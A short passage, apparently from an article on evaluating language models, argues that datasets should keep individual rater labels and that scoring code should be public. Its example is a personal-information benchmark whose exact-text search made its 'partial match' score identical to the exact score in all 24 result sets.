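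None of this is possible if the dataset's makers threw away the individual labels. Jha wanted to study four preference datasets but had to drop two, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it contained only combined scores. The scoring code should also be public. The personal information benchmark originally reported a "partial match" score next to the exact one, and the two were identical in all 24 sets of results. The code located each predicted name by searching for its exact text, so it almost never registered a partial overlap.
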